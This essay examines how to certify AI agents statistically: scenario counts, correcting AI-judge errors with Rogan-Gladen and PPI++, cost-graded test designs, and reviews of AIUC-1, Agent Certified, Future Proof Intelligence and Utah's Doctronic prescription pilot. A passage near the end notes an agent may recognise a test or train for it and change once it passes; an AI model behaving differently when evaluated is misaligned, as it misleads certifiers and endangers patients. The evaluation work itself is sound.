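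A scenario counts towards the 299 only if it gives the agent a chance to make the mistake. A tester can put a temptation, such as a payment key in an open file, in every scenario, but then the 1% applies only to situations of that kind. If one ordinary task in 50 contains such a temptation, a 1% failure rate on those tasks means the agent makes the mistake in 0.02% of all tasks. Running a few scenarios repeatedly can't replace testing more of them, because it can't reveal a mistake that only a different scenario would provoke.

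### Correcting for the judge's errors

So far the calculations assume perfect marking. Suppose instead that an AI judge gives the right verdict on 89.4% of the runs that should pass and 89.4% of those that should fail. The best judge in RuVerBench was this accurate on single coding criteria, and applying the figure to whole runs is an assumption. An agent that truly passes 95% of scenarios would appear to pass

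0.95 × 0.894 + 0.05 × 0.106 = 0.855, or about 85%

Solving this equation for the true rate gives the correction. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for AI judges:

true rate = (apparent rate + accuracy on fails − 1) / (accuracy on fails + accuracy on passes − 1)

The corrected rate here is (0.855 − 0.106) / 0.788, or 0.95. The correction removes the bias but makes the estimate noisier, because it divides the chance error in the apparent rate by 0.788. This multiplies the variance by 1/0.788², or 1.6, so keeping the same precision takes 1.6 times as many scenarios.

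The increase is larger than 1.6 because the judge's mistakes also move the apparent rate closer to 50%, where chance variation is greater. The table accounts for both effects.

| Agent's true pass rate | Perfect marking | Judge right 89.4% of the time | Judge right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 109 scenarios | 241 | 491 |
| 85% | 498 scenarios | 1,022 | 2,022 |

With 241 scenarios, the agent would need 189 passes from the judge, or 78%. An agent could therefore show that its true pass rate is above 80% with a raw score below 80%, which a certifier would have to explain carefully.

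These figures still treat the judge's accuracy as known. In practice, the certifier estimates it from a calibration set, a sample of runs that people have also marked. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is inaccurate, because the formula's denominator is then close to zero.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction carefully. It used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of points from different reviewers were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, GPT-5.4 correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers calculated confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the 82 reviewed papers and drawing new values for the judge's two accuracy rates, which accounts for uncertainty about both the papers and the judge. The intervals don't allow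 for the possibility that the judge was less accurate on the full set of 65,704 pairs than on the 164.

Suppose experts mark 200 runs by the agent under test, and about 80% pass. Averaging their marks gives a standard error of √(0.16/200), or 2.8 percentage points. Now suppose the certifier uses those 200 runs only to estimate a judge's accuracy, has the judge mark an unlimited number of other runs, and corrects the resulting score for the judge's errors. The standard error of the corrected score is still about 2.8 points, because the uncertainty about the judge's accuracy remains. In this example, using the judge gives no more precision than averaging the expert marks.

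The correction is worthwhile when the certifier can reuse calibration runs from earlier agents. But *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that reuse requires the judge to make errors at the same rates for every agent, so a reused calibration can't correct for a judge that favours the new agent.

Another method, PPI++, starts with the experts' average for this agent and uses the judge only to adjust it:

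score = expert average + λ × (judge's average on the other runs − judge's average on the expert-marked runs)

The multiplier λ is larger when the judge's marks follow the experts' marks more closely. With 200 expert-marked runs and 1,000 others, the standard error would fall from 2.8 to 2.1 points, about the same as if experts had marked 350 runs. Any bias the judge has toward this agent largely cancels out because it affects both of the judge's averages. PPI++ is therefore the better choice when a wrong certificate could do real harm.

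### Three designs

The designs below use these methods and assume that the judges are right 89.4% of the time. They don't count any gain in accuracy from having several judges vote, since different judges share many errors. "Expert-marked" means that two experts mark the run independently and a third settles any disagreement. One expert isn't enough, given how often doctors marking HealthBench disagreed.

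| | Low stakes | Medium stakes | High stakes | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Drafts that a person checks | Bookings and refunds up to a limit | Unsupervised prescription renewals | – |
| Cut score, and the good agent's true rate | 80%, 90% | 80%, 90% | 95%, 98% | Assumption |
| Scenarios drawn from the blueprint | 150 | 340 | 3,400 | Calculation |
| Runs of each scenario | 1, with a second run of 30 | 1, with a second run of 50 | 1, with four more of the 100 riskiest | Evidence for using few; numbers assumed |
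| Judges, each from a different developer | 3, taking turns | 3, marking every run | 5, marking every run | Evidence for variety; numbers assumed |
| Expert-marked runs by this agent | 15 (10%) | 90 (26%) | 340 (10%) | First assumed, others calculated |
| Expert-marked anchor runs from other agents | 500 | 120 | 450 | Calculation |
| Critical failures allowed | None | None | None | Assumption |
| Critical failure rate that a pass rules out | About 2% | 1% | 0.1% | Calculation |
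| Attempts allowed for each version, with fresh scenarios | 2 | 2 | 2 | Assumption |
| After a new model or harness | Repeat with judges only | Repeat in full | Repeat in full, under supervision until it passes | Assumption |
| Cost of scenarios and anchors | $140,000 | $190,000 | $1.8 million | Assumed prices |
| Further cost of each attempt | $3,000 | $18,000 | $130,000 | Assumed prices |

The **low-stakes** design accepts a 10% risk of a false pass on each attempt and has 80% power. It needs more anchors than the medium design because it estimates the judges' accuracy from earlier agents instead of paying experts to mark most of the new agent's work. The 15 expert-marked runs would reveal only a large drop in that accuracy. For example, if the judges were right on 60% of this agent's runs, the experts would find about six errors on average instead of one or two.

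**Medium and high stakes.** These designs keep the total risk of a false pass to about 5% over two attempts and have about 90% power on the pass rate. They use PPI++, for which the error variance near a cut score c is

c(1 − c)/m × [1 − r² × (N − m)/N]

where m is the number of expert-marked runs, N is the number of scenarios, and r is the correlation between the judge's and the experts' verdicts. At a cut score of 80%, the assumed accuracy implies r = 0.72. For the medium design, the standard error is then 3.3 points.

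These designs need so many scenarios because they allow no critical failures. They have 340 and 3,400 scenarios, rather than 299 and about 3,000, to allow for a judge that misses 10.6% of critical failures. Judges will also raise false alarms, so an expert has to check every run that any judge flags. If the judges' errors were independent, the expert could have to check 29% of runs in the medium design and 43% in the high-stakes one.

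A good agent could still fail certification. In the medium design, an agent with a 90% pass rate and a 0.1% critical failure rate would earn the certificate about 64% of the time if allowed one attempt and 87% if allowed two.

**Anchors and version changes.** In the medium design, 120 anchors give an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point shift in how often the judges pass a run, if about 14% of verdicts change by chance. The 450 anchors in the high-stakes design could detect a five-point shift. After a small change to an agent, such as a new prompt, its developer could rerun the medium test with judges only. The rerun's 340 scenarios would give an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about six points, assuming 15% of results change.

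**Cost.** The estimates assume $500 to write and check a scenario, $5 for a run, $1 for a judge's verdict, $130 for expert marking and $30 for checking a flagged run. None of these prices comes from a published budget, and a long or specialised task could cost ten times as much. The broad pattern, that writing scenarios costs far more than marking, doesn't depend on the exact prices. A certifier will therefore be tempted to reuse scenarios, which increases the risk of leaks. Replacing a third of the scenarios after each attempt would add $25,000, $57,000 and $570,000 to the cost of an attempt in the three designs.

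If a certifier has only one agent to test, checking an 80% pass rate may be cheapest without AI judges. Experts could mark all 109 runs for about $14,000, and the scenarios would cost about $55,000. AI judges become more useful when the test must also check for critical failures across hundreds of scenarios, or when many agents share the same scenarios and anchors.

### What existing schemes publish

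The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) has developed a private standard for agents called AIUC-1. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, reproduces the standard's requirements. Auditors accredited by AIUC assess a company's controls, while AIUC runs recurring technical tests and issues the certificate. AIUC discloses a commercial interest in such assurance.

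AIUC's standard requires tests by outside experts at least every three months. The tests cover harmful answers, answers outside the agent's intended scope, invented information and unauthorised use of tools. But the testing requirements don't specify a minimum number of scenarios or runs, a pass mark or a required level of agreement between raters. AIUC keeps its detailed list of required evidence in a separate online registry.

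UiPath, which sells automation software, says evaluators tested its suite of AI products in more than 2,000 risk scenarios for its certification. An earlier UiPath announcement mentioned more than 1,000. If there were no failures in 2,000 independent scenarios, the failure rate would probably be below 0.15%. If the scenarios were divided equally among UiPath's three named products, the upper limit for each would be about 0.45%. How much the total shows about reliability therefore depends on the number of failures and how the scenarios were divided.

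AIUC-1 also gives a 10% change in evaluation performance as an example of one that should need formal approval. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70%, a company would need about 290 scenarios per version if the versions faced different scenarios, or about 120 if they faced the same ones and 15% of results changed.

Future Proof Intelligence's *European AI Agent Certification Standard* (2026) scores an agent from 0 to 10 on seven dimensions, such as safety, governance and limits on autonomy. The assessor bases the scores on documents from the company that operates the agent, including policies, test reports and logs. The six-week process has no step in which the assessor runs the agent. The operator must report how many test cases it uses to check for regressions, but the scoring rubric sets no minimum.

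Agent Certified's *Certification Tier Specification* (2026) requires a score of 35 out of 100 for the "Certified" tier, with at least 4 on every dimension. The certificate is valid for 12 months. The points are for an operator's controls, so a score of 35 can't be compared with a 35% pass rate on tasks.

The standard states as a principle that two assessors with the same evidence should score within one point of each other on each dimension, but it gives no data on how often they do. Even if they always did, one could score a point higher on all seven dimensions, making the total scores differ by ten, which is half the width of the "Certified" tier. A one-point difference could also decide whether an agent gets any certificate, if one assessor gives it 4 on its weakest dimension and the other gives it 3.

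The rules are also easy to misapply. One of the standard's own examples places a customer service agent with 63 points in the "Advanced" tier, which requires at least 6 on every dimension. The agent scored 5 for the quality of its information, so it should be in the tier below.

After a change of model, the operator has up to 90 days to start recertification. During that time, the certificate may describe an agent that nobody uses any more.

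In January 2026, Utah allowed Doctronic to test an AI system that renews existing prescriptions. Under the agreement published by the Utah Department of Commerce (2026), the state waives certain rules but does not endorse the system, so the pilot is closer to a supervised trial than to a licence.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) describes three phases of review. In the first, a physician reviews every prescription renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. In the second, a clinician reviews renewals soon after they go out. In the third, clinicians review only a random sample. The department says the system must show "consistent safety" before moving to the next phase but gives no numerical threshold.

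Other accounts give conflicting numbers. Healthesystems says the first phase covers 250 patients and the second another 1,000. Medical Economics (2026) and Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* say physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and Dinsmore adds that they then sample about 10%. The difference matters because the pilot covers 192 drugs, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), so a first phase of 250 patients would average only 1.3 per drug.

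In early results that appeared in May, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's own physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. TechTarget reports that the system referred the other 28% to a physician. If these results came from 250 cases, the 95% confidence interval for agreement would be about 87% to 95%. The physicians were reviewing the system's recommendations, so they may have agreed more readily than if they had decided independently.

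According to slides from the State of Utah, clinicians agreed with the system as often as with one another. This comparison is useful, but the standard is easy to meet when clinicians often disagree. The disagreements are more informative. About three months into the pilot, an update in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that none of the reported disagreements was rated above "minor-to-moderate risk" and that the office had received no reports of serious incidents. If the system completed 1,250 renewals without a serious error, the rate of serious errors would be below about 0.24%, provided that reviewers would have noticed such an error.

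| | AIUC-1 | Future Proof Intelligence | Utah pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| What assessors examine | Controls and tests of the agent | Documents about the agent | Real renewals |
| Minimum number of scenarios | None in the testing requirements | None in the scoring rubric | None in the state's letter; other accounts conflict |
| Agreement between raters | No requirement in the testing rules | Within one point on each dimension, as a principle | "As often as they agree with each other" |
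| Pass mark | None in the testing requirements | 35 out of 100, and 4 on each dimension | No numerical threshold in the state's letter |
| Later checks | At least every three months | Yearly, and after major changes | Monthly reports from the company |

None of these documents gives enough information to calculate the chance of a false pass. AIUC and Utah could provide most of the missing information by publishing the number of independent cases, the number of failures and a sample of cases marked by two people. Future Proof Intelligence would first have to test the agents.

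### Examination or supervised practice?

Utah's approach reflects a serious objection to one-off examinations. An agent may recognise the test or have trained for it, and may change as soon as it passes. Supervised practice uses real work, so nobody has to design an exam blueprint, which could be wrong, or pay people to invent cases. It can also continue for as long as the agent is in use.

Medicine has moved partly in this direction. Margolis and colleagues report that several American specialty boards now send doctors a few questions every month or two instead of holding an occasional large examination. These programmes are for doctors who are already certified, so they support continued checks after a first examination but not dropping that examination.

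Supervised practice also puts real people at risk and leaves the choice of cases to chance. If a dangerous drug interaction occurs in one renewal request in 500, there is only a 39% chance that it will appear among 250 patients. With an examination, the certifier can include 30 such cases, give different agents equally difficult work, and stop a poor agent before it reaches a patient.

Who should make this decision became a dispute in Utah. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The department refused on the grounds that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. This is a good answer for the first phase, but it doesn't settle when that review should end.

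Monitoring after release can be slow to find a problem. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 renewals a month, physicians review a random 10%, and an update raises the rate of harmful errors to 1%. The reviewers would have a 63% chance of seeing at least one such error in the first month and a 95% chance within three months. By then, about 30 patients would have received a harmful renewal. Retesting the new version before release could catch the problem earlier.

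For high-stakes work, it makes sense to use both methods. An agent could first pass an examination the size of the medium design, then work with a physician checking every decision until it had completed 3,000 relevant cases without a critical error. At $30 per check, those reviews would cost $90,000, while writing 3,000 scenarios would cost $1.5 million. Moving to 10% sampling early would slow the collection of evidence, because the agent would have to handle 30,000 cases for physicians to review 3,000.
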